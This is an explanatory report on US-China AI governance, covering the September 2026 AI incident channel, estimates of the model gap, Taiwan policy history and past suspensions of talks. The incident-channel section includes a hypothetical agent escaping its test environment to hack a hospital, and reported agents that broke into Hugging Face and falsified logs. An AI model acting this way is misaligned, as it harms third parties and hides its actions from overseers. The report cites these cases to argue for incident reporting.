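# US-China cooperation on AI governance and the Taiwan Strait dispute

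## Background on the AI rivalry and the dispute over Taiwan

The United States and China develop most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for the commercial and military advantage these systems may bring, but in September 2026 they also agreed to discuss the dangers. The two governments have been in dispute for more than seventy years over Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people that China claims as its territory. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan but is its main arms supplier.

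President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi warned Trump against a major disruption of relations over Taiwan and proposed closer cooperation on keeping AI under human control, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* (2026).

### Why rivals might want common rules

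AI governance means the laws, agreements, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Most of it is domestic, but some of AI's risks cross borders. Those risks come mainly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

Neither the US nor China would gain from an AI accident or from the loss of control of an AI system, wherever it happened. In the simplest case, an AI system that runs part of a power grid or a stock exchange could fail by accident, and the damage could reach other countries before anyone understood the cause. Loss of control is the more extreme worry, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

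Misuse by third parties also threatens both countries. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall such a model once copies are in circulation. In July 2026, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model trailed the best American systems by a wide margin, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that had no active defenders. AISI has warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models, as quoted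 in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

War could also start by mistake if a commander acted on a false alarm from an AI system, or if one government mistook a malfunction in the other's system for an attack. Agreed warnings and limits on the use of AI could lower that risk, even between states that trust each other very little.

A country that holds back on AI may lose its position. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Although measurements of the lead are useful, Qian thinks fear of losing a race drives the debate more than they do.

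### How far apart the best models are

Most estimates published in 2026 put Chinese models somewhere between four and eight months behind, depending on which models and skills the evaluators compare.

The longest of these lags comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* gets one ability score, θ*ᵢ*, and each task *j* one difficulty score, δ*ⱼ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is

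*p* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a typical task the American model had more than ten times the odds.

DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months. CAISI attributes some of the difference to the choice of tests. It had committed to its tests in advance, and some of them are not public. On one of the private tests, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. On a well-known public test of science questions, the scores were 96% and 90%. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the independent firm Artificial Analysis found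 a steady gap, while CAISI found a widening one.

Other evaluators found similar lags. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports on an AISI evaluation that looked only at cyber skills. It found that two leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

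The gap between US and Chinese models looks smaller in raw scores than in estimates of months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top models at 2.7%. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October on a test called LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. These figures do not really contradict the estimates in months, because a few points near the top of a scale can represent months of work.

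Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). On 26 October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was within three points of the leader. A month later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave scores of 65 for the top American model and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, so the increase from three points to 18 is not a reliable measure of one month's change. Ahmed also cites an Epoch estimate that puts the gap at six to seven months; the nine months in the article's headline is a projection.

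An American lead of roughly half a year fits most of this evidence. Americans have reason to protect a lead that long, but it is short enough for them to fear losing it. An agreement on frontier AI without China would leave out developers who are only months behind the leaders.

### Taiwan's status

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 until its defeat in 1945, when the Republic of China (ROC), then the government of China under the Nationalist Party, took over the island. By 1949 the Nationalists were losing a civil war to the Communists, who founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) on the mainland that year. The Nationalist government withdrew to Taiwan and kept the name Republic of China. President Harry Truman at first seemed ready to let the Communists take the island, but when the Korean War broke out in June 1950 he sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait.

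Taiwan began to democratize in the 1980s. It now has its own constitution, elections, currency, passports and armed forces, and the PRC has never governed it. Polls have long found that most people there call themselves Taiwanese and favour the status quo, in which the island runs its own affairs without declaring independence. DNA India's *Trump signals 'no support' for Taiwanese independence post China visit* (2026) explains this preference largely by fear of a Chinese attack. *Averting War* (Anders, Chen-Wernick and colleagues, 2026), a student task-force report from the University of Washington, sees it as a settled political choice that grew out of the island's history. Each explanation may apply to different voters.

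Under its one-China principle, Beijing holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the PRC is its only legal government. Xi restated the claim on 12 November 2026. Obozrevatel's *Трамп зробив гучну заяву щодо Тайваню на перемовинах із Сі Цзіньпіном* (2026) reports that Xi called unification a historic mission and said he preferred to achieve it peacefully, under "one country, two systems", the formula Beijing applied to Hong Kong. He offered Taiwan dialogue if it accepted the one-China principle, though Beijing has never ruled out force.

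The American one-China *policy* sounds similar to Beijing's one-China principle but commits Washington to less. The United States recognises the PRC as the government of China. It acknowledges Beijing's view that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it, and insists that the two sides settle the matter peacefully. The policy rests on several documents of unequal legal weight.

US policy on Taiwan rests partly on three joint communiqués with Beijing, which are government statements, not treaties. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, Washington acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the strait regarded Taiwan as part of one China and said it "does not challenge that position". In the second, which took effect on 1 January 1979, it recognised the PRC and limited itself to unofficial ties with Taiwan. In the third, of August 1982, it said it did not seek a long-term policy of selling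 arms to Taiwan and intended to reduce the sales gradually.

The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 is a statute, so a president cannot set it aside by agreement with Beijing. Congress passed it after the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing. The act does not commit the United States to fight for Taiwan, but it provides for the sale of defensive arms to the island, requires the United States to keep the capacity to resist coercion of it, and treats any attempt to decide Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a matter of grave concern.

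The Reagan administration gave Taiwan the Six Assurances in 1982 to calm its fears about the third communiqué. Washington said it had not agreed to set an end date for arms sales, to consult Beijing about them, or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. It also said it would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing or press Taipei to negotiate, and that its position on sovereignty over Taiwan had not changed. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi presses Trump to ‘oppose’ Taiwan independence in stark call* (2026) paraphrases the assurance about consultation as a pledge not to consult Beijing. The 1982 wording is narrower, since it covers only what Washington had agreed to at the time. The assurances are policy, not law, so a president has more room to depart from them than from the Taiwan Relations Act.

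Most presidents have refused to say whether American forces would defend Taiwan. This "strategic ambiguity" is meant to deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence, since neither can be sure what the United States would do. Goldstein (2025), who argues for American restraint in *Target Taiwan*, thinks an open promise of defence could provoke the war it was meant to prevent. Matthew Turpin, one of the specialists whom the Brookings Institution and RAND convened for *Cross-Strait crossroads* by Hass, Blanchette and colleagues, argued that China's military build-up has undone the old bargain and that a clearer commitment would reduce the risk of miscalculation. Hass and Blanchette trace the disagreement to different assumptions about how Beijing reads American signals, and see too little evidence to settle it.

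### "Does not support" and "opposes"

For years American officials have said that the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence. Beijing wants them to say they "oppose" it. Xi asked President Joe Biden for this in November 2024, Chinese officials asked the Trump administration privately in 2025, and Xi asked again at the White House on 24 September 2026, as Business Standard's *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (2026) recounts.

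As long as Washington merely does not support Taiwanese independence, it can accept any outcome that Beijing and Taipei reach peacefully. If it opposed independence, it would rule out one of those outcomes, and Beijing might expect it to help prevent that outcome. Business Standard quotes Jennifer Welch of Bloomberg Economics, who worked on China and Taiwan at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, as saying that "oppose" implies an active effort to contain the forces that Beijing regards as pro-independence. Hass and Blanchette observe that Beijing treats support for the status quo as nearly equivalent to support for independence, so opposing independence could put Washington at odds with ordinary Taiwanese politics as well as with a formal declaration.

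The United States has so far kept its old wording on Taiwan independence. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Trump had said the United States "does not support" it. Xinhua did not quote him at greater length, so the context of the remark is unclear.

### Degrees of Chinese pressure

Chinese pressure on Taiwan ranges from diplomacy to the threat of invasion. Beijing's diplomats persuade other governments to shun the island, for instance by telling them that UN General Assembly Resolution 2758, which gave China's seat to the PRC in 1971, also settled who owns Taiwan. Hass and Blanchette point out that the resolution's text does not support this. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Beijing was relying more on diplomatic isolation and less on displays of force, and had pressed countries to keep Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, out of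 their airspace.

Analysts use the term "gray zone" for coercion that stays below the threshold of armed conflict. Aircraft and ships of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, patrol near Taiwan, Chinese coast guard vessels enter waters that Taiwan polices, and the PLA rehearses parts of an attack in large exercises. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations, another contributor to the Brookings volume, believes that these operations prepare the conditions for war and are already weakening Taiwanese confidence. The operations also make it harder for Taiwan to decide how to spend its defense budget, because the conspicuous ships and aircraft that can answer a patrol would be less useful against an invasion than drones, mines and anti-ship missiles.

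A quarantine would go further, with Chinese coast guard ships stopping and inspecting vessels bound for Taiwan. Beijing could call this law enforcement, since it regards the island as its own. In a blockade, the PLA would cut off sea and air traffic by force, which international law treats as an act of war. The two might be hard to tell apart in the first days, and Washington would have to choose its response while the facts were still in dispute.

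Invasion is the most dangerous course and the hardest to carry out. Goldstein judges that China could probably succeed and cites war games in which the United States loses several aircraft carriers. A direct clash between the two countries could also escalate to nuclear weapons. American officials said in October 2026 that an invasion before 2028 was becoming less likely, according to La Jornada's *Trump afirma que EE.UU. no apoya la independencia de Taiwán dice China* (2026). That assessment is somewhat reassuring about invasion, but it is little help in judging the risk of a quarantine or a blockade.

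### Where the two subjects meet

Beijing can stop talks on AI in response to US actions on Taiwan. According to Vedomosti's *Трамп* (2026), the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported in September, before the White House summit, that China had warned Xi might not meet Trump if the United States approved new arms for the island. The summit went ahead, and the two governments announced their AI dialogue the next day. Goldstein says that cooperation on problems such as controlling AI would be impossible without the one-China policy. At Shenzhen, Xi kept both subjects under discussion, which suggests that Beijing does not yet think it has to choose between them.

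Taiwan also makes most of the advanced chips used to train and run frontier AI. Qian identifies advanced chips and memory as the binding constraint on Chinese developers' computing power, and American developers depend on Taiwanese factories too. A blockade or war would therefore damage the AI industry regardless of any diplomatic agreement.

If a war came, both armed forces would use AI to sort intelligence, pick targets, guide drones and attack networks. Those systems would make mistakes in the crisis where commanders had the least time to catch them.

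## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to build a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They had also committed, in a statement from the Biden years, to keeping nuclear weapons out of AI's control. Neither government had accepted a limit on its AI development that the other could check.

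### Five levels of cooperation

"Cooperation on AI" can mean a single meeting of diplomats or a treaty with inspectors, so it helps to ask what an agreement requires a government to do.

Talking is the least demanding form of cooperation, because officials can explain their government's worries, listen to the other side's, and go home without changing anything. Exchanging safety practices is harder because each side has to share something useful, such as how its testers check whether a model can break into a computer network. Both governments have a reason to hold back, since a careful description of that test could also help someone carry out the attack.

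Reporting incidents means telling a rival about one's own failures quickly, before all the facts are known. Declaring a shared principle publicly commits a government to a rule of conduct but gives the other side no agreed way to detect a breach. Accepting verified limits is the most demanding level, because a government must restrict what it or its companies do with AI and let the other side confirm that it has done so.

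| Level | What a government has to do | US-China steps |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Send officials and listen | Decision to hold talks, November 2023; Geneva meeting, May 2024; the summits of 2026 and the New York consultations of September; Super Intelligence Dialogue, announced September 2026 |
| Exchanging safety practices | Hand over methods for testing and controlling models | An American expectation, stated in November 2026 |
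| Notifying incidents | Warn the other side promptly of serious failures | Incident channel, agreed in September 2026 and still being set up on 10 November |
| Declaring a shared principle | Commit in public to a rule of conduct | Statement on AI and nuclear weapons, November 2024; Chinese proposal on human control of AI, November 2026 |
| Accepting verified limits | Restrict its own AI and let the other side check | None announced |

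Governments do not have to take these steps in order, and the steps do not always get harder from one row to the next. A government that never meant to let AI launch nuclear weapons gives up little by promising not to, while an honest incident report always embarrasses the government that sends it.

### The Geneva talks of 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes that meeting as the first official US-China dialogue on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The two delegations issued no joint statement.

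In a paper for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Camp and Bachman call the results modest. The most significant advance they identify is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how much the Geneva talks contributed, since the leaders made the statement themselves at a summit.

It is also unclear why no second round followed. The Biden administration had little time to arrange one, as it left office eight months after Geneva. The Trump administration put innovation ahead of regulation, and Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive rules could paralyse AI development. Two months later, Camp and Bachman wrote that Trump's officials had not yet indicated whether they would continue the talks. They also pointed to sharper commercial competition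 after the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and to disagreement over how far the United Nations should oversee AI. These conditions made another round harder to arrange, but they do not show which government let the talks lapse.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, while his own officials were accusing China of stealing American AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese entities to take frontier AI from American companies. If the administration believes this, it will be cautious about telling Chinese officials how American laboratories test their best models.

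According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (17 May 2026), Trump and Xi agreed on a general formula for relations, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Trump would host Xi in Washington in the autumn.

Specialists differed on what the summit meant for AI. An analysis from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited it with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue between the two countries. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University, described the promise of the newly announced channels as uncertain.

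The caution was reasonable, because official AI talks were still only a plan two months later. Asia Times (2026) reports that Reuters broke the news of the planned dialogue on 21 July, and that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were to top the agenda in Washington. Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that Beijing was gaining an advantage in AI, and expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever came of the talks. Their explanations of American motives were guesses, but they suggest that the Chinese press saw little goodwill behind the proposal.

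### The September agreement

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, four days before the Washington summit. *Bessent* (Sedensky 2026) reports that the American side proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent argued that the world's two leading AI powers should be more transparent with each other, as they would with any activity that crosses borders.

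The Chinese account of the same meeting contained much less about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, is mostly about trade and ends with a single sentence saying that the teams also discussed AI-related issues. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow, although at that point only the Americans had announced it, as a proposal.

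China publicly agreed after the summit. On 26 September, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They also promised to work faster on crisis communication between their armed forces.

The American terms appear in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on 25 September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI, which establishes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, sets November as the deadline for the next exchange, and provides for a bilateral incident channel. The word "next" implies that American officials were already counting an earlier exchange,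 most likely the one in New York.

This kind of dialogue requires the two governments to meet. The channel requires more, but the fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

American officials have also tried to keep the arrangement small. Kratsios wrote after the summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. A telephone line between the two capitals is compatible with that position, but verified limits probably are not, since somebody would need the authority to check American companies. Trump separately objected that new guardrails could make the United States lose its lead.

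Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September result may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he reasons that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still sees some value in dialogue to build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

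Others interviewed by VOA set a modest standard for success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit", and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that even a small agreement could provide a foundation for later ones. Sisson and McGuire both expect little more in the short run than talks and perhaps a warning system, but they disagree about whether these would lead to further progress. The Geneva talks give some support to McGuire's doubts, since the one meeting did not lead to a series.

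### One dialogue under two names

According to the American fact sheet, the two leaders agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence." Trump prefers the term and had used it at the United Nations earlier that month.

Beijing used a different name for the talks. Its statement of 26 September called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Reuters reported that China said it valued Washington's use of the American term, politely acknowledging the term without adopting it. In November, Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) covered a speech in which Bessent had spoken of a dialogue on "SI", but rendered this as a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

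Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so both names can cover the same systems and the difference could be harmless branding. But researchers have long used the term more narrowly, for systems that far exceed human ability in almost every field. If a fairly ordinary AI program caused an accident, a government that didn't want to report it could argue that no "SI incident" had occurred. A shared definition of an incident would remove that excuse, whatever the two sides called the technology.

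### Bessent's speech of 10 November

At the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations gala in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text the Treasury released. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two countries' systems.

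He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He added that they were setting up a direct channel so that either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

If the first two items happen, the two countries would move from talking to exchanging safety practices. Bessent presented both as expectations. On human judgment, he spoke of comparing methods for human control and did not announce a joint rule requiring it, so his remark commits the United States to less than it might seem to.

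His wording on the channel was slightly firmer. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, describes the two countries as "establishing" it, while The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they had agreed to establish it. By either account, the channel was still being set up seven weeks after the Washington summit.

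Bessent said that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China" and that their interests would not always coincide. He also argued that advances in AI would create new risks for the two countries to manage together.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the November deadline

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi proposed closer cooperation on keeping AI under human control, IBTimes UK reported. The proposal is a step towards a shared principle, but the United States would have to make a matching commitment for it to become one.

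The leaders' public opening remarks dealt with subjects other than AI. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Xi spoke of stable relations, while Trump mentioned Iran, energy shipments, trade and American farmers. They met amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced chips. Chen told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that both governments might want to begin with something simple to build trust. This argument makes sense, though soybean purchases may not build the kind of trust the governments need to report AI incidents to each other.

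It is uncertain whether officials held the dialogue's November round as a separate meeting and, if they did, who attended and what resulted. VOA had expected the round around or during the APEC summit. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. If the governments counted that meeting as the exchange they had promised, they could have met the deadline without bringing together the specialists who would have to design the channel.

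The two presidents agreed on a Board of Trade in Beijing in May. China's Commerce Ministry has since announced that the board held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November and that its agricultural working group would meet soon. A similar notice for the AI dialogue, with a date, a list of participants and a next step, would be good evidence that the two governments had done more than agree to talk.

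### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own by running programs and using websites. The agent escapes its test environment and, without anyone ordering it to, breaks into a Shanghai hospital's network. Doctors lose access to patient records, and Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in the United States. Unless someone tells them otherwise, they may well suspect the American government.

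Similar incidents have already happened on a smaller scale. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Both governments have announced that they will build the channel. For it to work in the hospital case, they would also need a way to learn of the break-in, a rule for when to report it, people to send and receive the warning, and some protection for the warning's contents.

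#### A duty to report at home

Washington cannot warn Beijing about an AI accident that a company has kept secret, perhaps for fear of lawsuits, regulators or losing customers. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

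Parts of such systems exist. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. That may be soon enough for a regulator who wants to learn from an accident, but a hospital without its records needs help the same day. The main US federal guide to AI risk was voluntary when Camp and Bachman reviewed it in 2025. That year, China's internet regulator issued rules giving operators of critical infrastructure as little as an hour to report serious network incidents. Those rules would help Beijing hear from a Chinese hospital under attack, but would do less to make a Chinese developer admit that its agent had attacked an American hospital.

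Even a strict reporting duty works only once the company knows what its system has done. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A rule requiring a report within an hour of discovery would have produced a warning a week after the attack ended. Companies would therefore have to monitor their agents closely enough to recognise an escape while it is happening.

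#### A threshold

The two governments also have to agree on which incidents deserve a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Under that rule, Washington would report the hospital break-in as soon as it learned of it, even if the agent had done no damage.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under a rule based on harm, the warning might come only after the hospital's records had become unavailable. The original American proposal covered incidents that could affect national security, which is harder to apply because officials could spend hours deciding whether an attack on one civilian hospital qualified.

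A low threshold produces early warnings but also many trivial ones, and officials who receive a message every day may overlook the important one. A high threshold delays warnings until the damage is done. The governments could reduce the problem by using several thresholds. Technical staff would exchange notices about unauthorised access, ministers would become involved when a hospital or power grid stopped working, and the most dangerous cases would go to the two leaders. Sisson similarly told VOA that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command or comparably critical infrastructure.

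Sisson also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The hospital case is an accident, and admitting it early could prevent a false accusation. If criminals had used an American model for such an attack, Washington could still help by sharing what it knew about them. A government that ordered the attack would have no reason to report it honestly, and might use the channel to pass it off as an accident.

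It is also unclear who is responsible for some incidents. According to Bessent, each country alerts the other to incidents involving "its" models. That is clear enough when a company runs the model on its own servers. But if a gang in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it against an American hospital, Beijing might not know, and might deny that the model was still China's responsibility.

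#### People to call

Someone must be available at any hour to answer warnings sent through the channel. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. In the United States, CAISI would be an obvious candidate because its staff already test frontier models.

Bessent and He, who handled the subject in September, are senior economic officials. They can settle the terms of a communication channel but would be poorly placed to judge whether strange network traffic came from a runaway AI agent. Camp and Bachman recommended in 2025 that more scientists and technical experts join the unofficial dialogues between the two countries. People who had met there would at least know whom they were dealing with in an emergency. The contacts would also need authority to send a first warning before every ministry had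 approved the wording.

#### Protection for what the warning contains

A useful warning to Shanghai would include the time of the intrusion, the addresses of the servers involved, the parts of the network the agent had reached and a way to shut it out. If the agent had discovered an unknown flaw in widely used software, a full description would help the hospital fix it but would also give China's intelligence services a way into other networks. The hospital's reply could contain patient data or reveal weaknesses in Chinese systems.

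The sender also has to worry about how the information will be used. Beijing could publish an American admission to embarrass Washington, or the company could face claims in a Chinese court. An agreement could limit use of the information to containing the incident and bar both governments from publishing it without consent, but it would be difficult to enforce. Triolo believes that the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

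#### An older model

Governments solved a version of this problem after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster with the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both the United States and China have joined. It applies when a release of radioactive material could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The convention lists what a warning must contain, requires contact points that are available at all times, and lets governments supply information in confidence.

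The comparison with nuclear accidents is weak in one respect, because an AI agent may not leave a trace as detectable as radiation. Swedish monitors detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, and a government that knows its neighbours will find out has a strong reason to disclose an accident first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, tried to erase their traces. In the hospital case, Chinese investigators might never discover that an AI system was responsible, so the American government would have to volunteer a fact that it could probably have kept secret. It would be more likely to do so if it expected Beijing to do the same, and if relations at the time were good enough for officials to risk the admission.

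## How disputes over Taiwan have stopped talks on other subjects

Between 2007 and 2024, Beijing called off or suspended talks with Washington at least six times to protest American dealings with Taiwan. The talks covered subjects including safety at sea, drug trafficking, nuclear weapons and climate change. Most of the talks eventually resumed, some within weeks and others after two years. These cases are the best available guide to how a dispute over Taiwan might affect the new AI dialogue and its incident channel.

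### Linkage, insulation and talks that lapse

Linkage means making talks on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another. Insulation, the opposite policy, means keeping talks on one subject going whatever happens on another. The term "linkage" became common in 1969, when President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger tried to make progress on arms control depend on Soviet help with Vietnam and the Middle East.

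Washington has also restricted contacts with China in response to disputes. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2013), a history written for Congress, records that the United States suspended military contacts and arms sales to China after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane, and China detained the American crew for 11 days. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then limited military contacts to those he approved case by case.

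More recently, American officials have tended to argue that disputes should not interrupt talks on other subjects. Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said in 2011 that neither side should use military contacts as a reward or a punishment. Chinese officials have openly rejected that idea. In September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, that Washington wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too.

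Talks can also end without either government linking them to a dispute. Officials leave office, their successors have other priorities, and nobody proposes another meeting. The Geneva talks on AI seem to have lapsed this way, since neither government announced that it was breaking them off. A government that stops talks over a dispute usually leaves clearer evidence, because it wants the other side to know why. It names the conduct it objects to and often sets a condition for resuming.

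China's stated reason for refusing contact may not be the real one, or may be only part of it. In June 2010 the PLA declined to host Defense Secretary Robert Gates and blamed arms sales to Taiwan. But South Korea had just announced that North Korea, which Beijing supported, had sunk a South Korean warship, so Kan thinks the timing may have been awkward for other reasons. The PLA also stopped sending officers to a Pentagon study center in Hawaii in 2002, when students from Taiwan began to attend. By 2010 the US military had concluded that the Taiwanese students were a convenient excuse.

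### Why Beijing stops talks

Most ways Beijing could punish the United States over Taiwan are dangerous or expensive. Military moves risk a clash, and trade sanctions hurt Chinese companies as well as American ones. Cancelling a meeting does China little harm, and Beijing can reverse the decision by proposing a new date. Cancelling also lets Chinese leaders show their public and other governments that they do not accept arms sales to Taiwan as routine.

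Suspending talks hurts Washington most when it wants them more than Beijing does. For decades, American officers sought contact with the PLA to prevent accidents and learn about its forces, while the PLA often seemed able to do without it. Kan describes a long debate in Washington over whether American eagerness gave the PLA leverage. The PLA could gain once by suspending contacts and again by choosing when to resume them. One option Kan sets out is for the US military to ask for fewer meetings.

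The two armed forces also disagree about what their talks are for. A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Kan summarises, found that American officers wanted to start with low-level contacts and build towards strategic agreement, while the PLA wanted the strategic agreement first. Chen Zhou, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, said in 2011 that Western militaries see transparency as the basis of trust, while the PLA needs trust before it can be transparent. On that view, it makes sense to stop safety talks after an arms sale, because the sale has damaged the trust the talks required.

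Suspending talks probably achieves little. None of the suspensions led the United States to reverse the action that provoked it. Kan points out that Beijing retaliated against the United States but not against Taiwan, which had asked for the weapons, and that the measures most affected the US Navy, the service most in favour of contacts.

The suspensions may have somewhat affected the timing of US arms sales to Taiwan. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama held back pending sales and then notified Congress of them in large batches, and Obama announced no major sale in 2009. Critics believed each delay raised Beijing's hopes that American policy would change and encouraged it to demand more.

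### The arms sales of 2008 and 2010

On 3 October 2008 the Bush administration notified Congress of proposed arms sales to Taiwan worth $6.5 billion, including Patriot missiles and Apache helicopters. Four days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Qin Gang confirmed that China had cut back military exchanges, according to AFP's *US arms sales threaten peace in Taiwan Strait* (2008).

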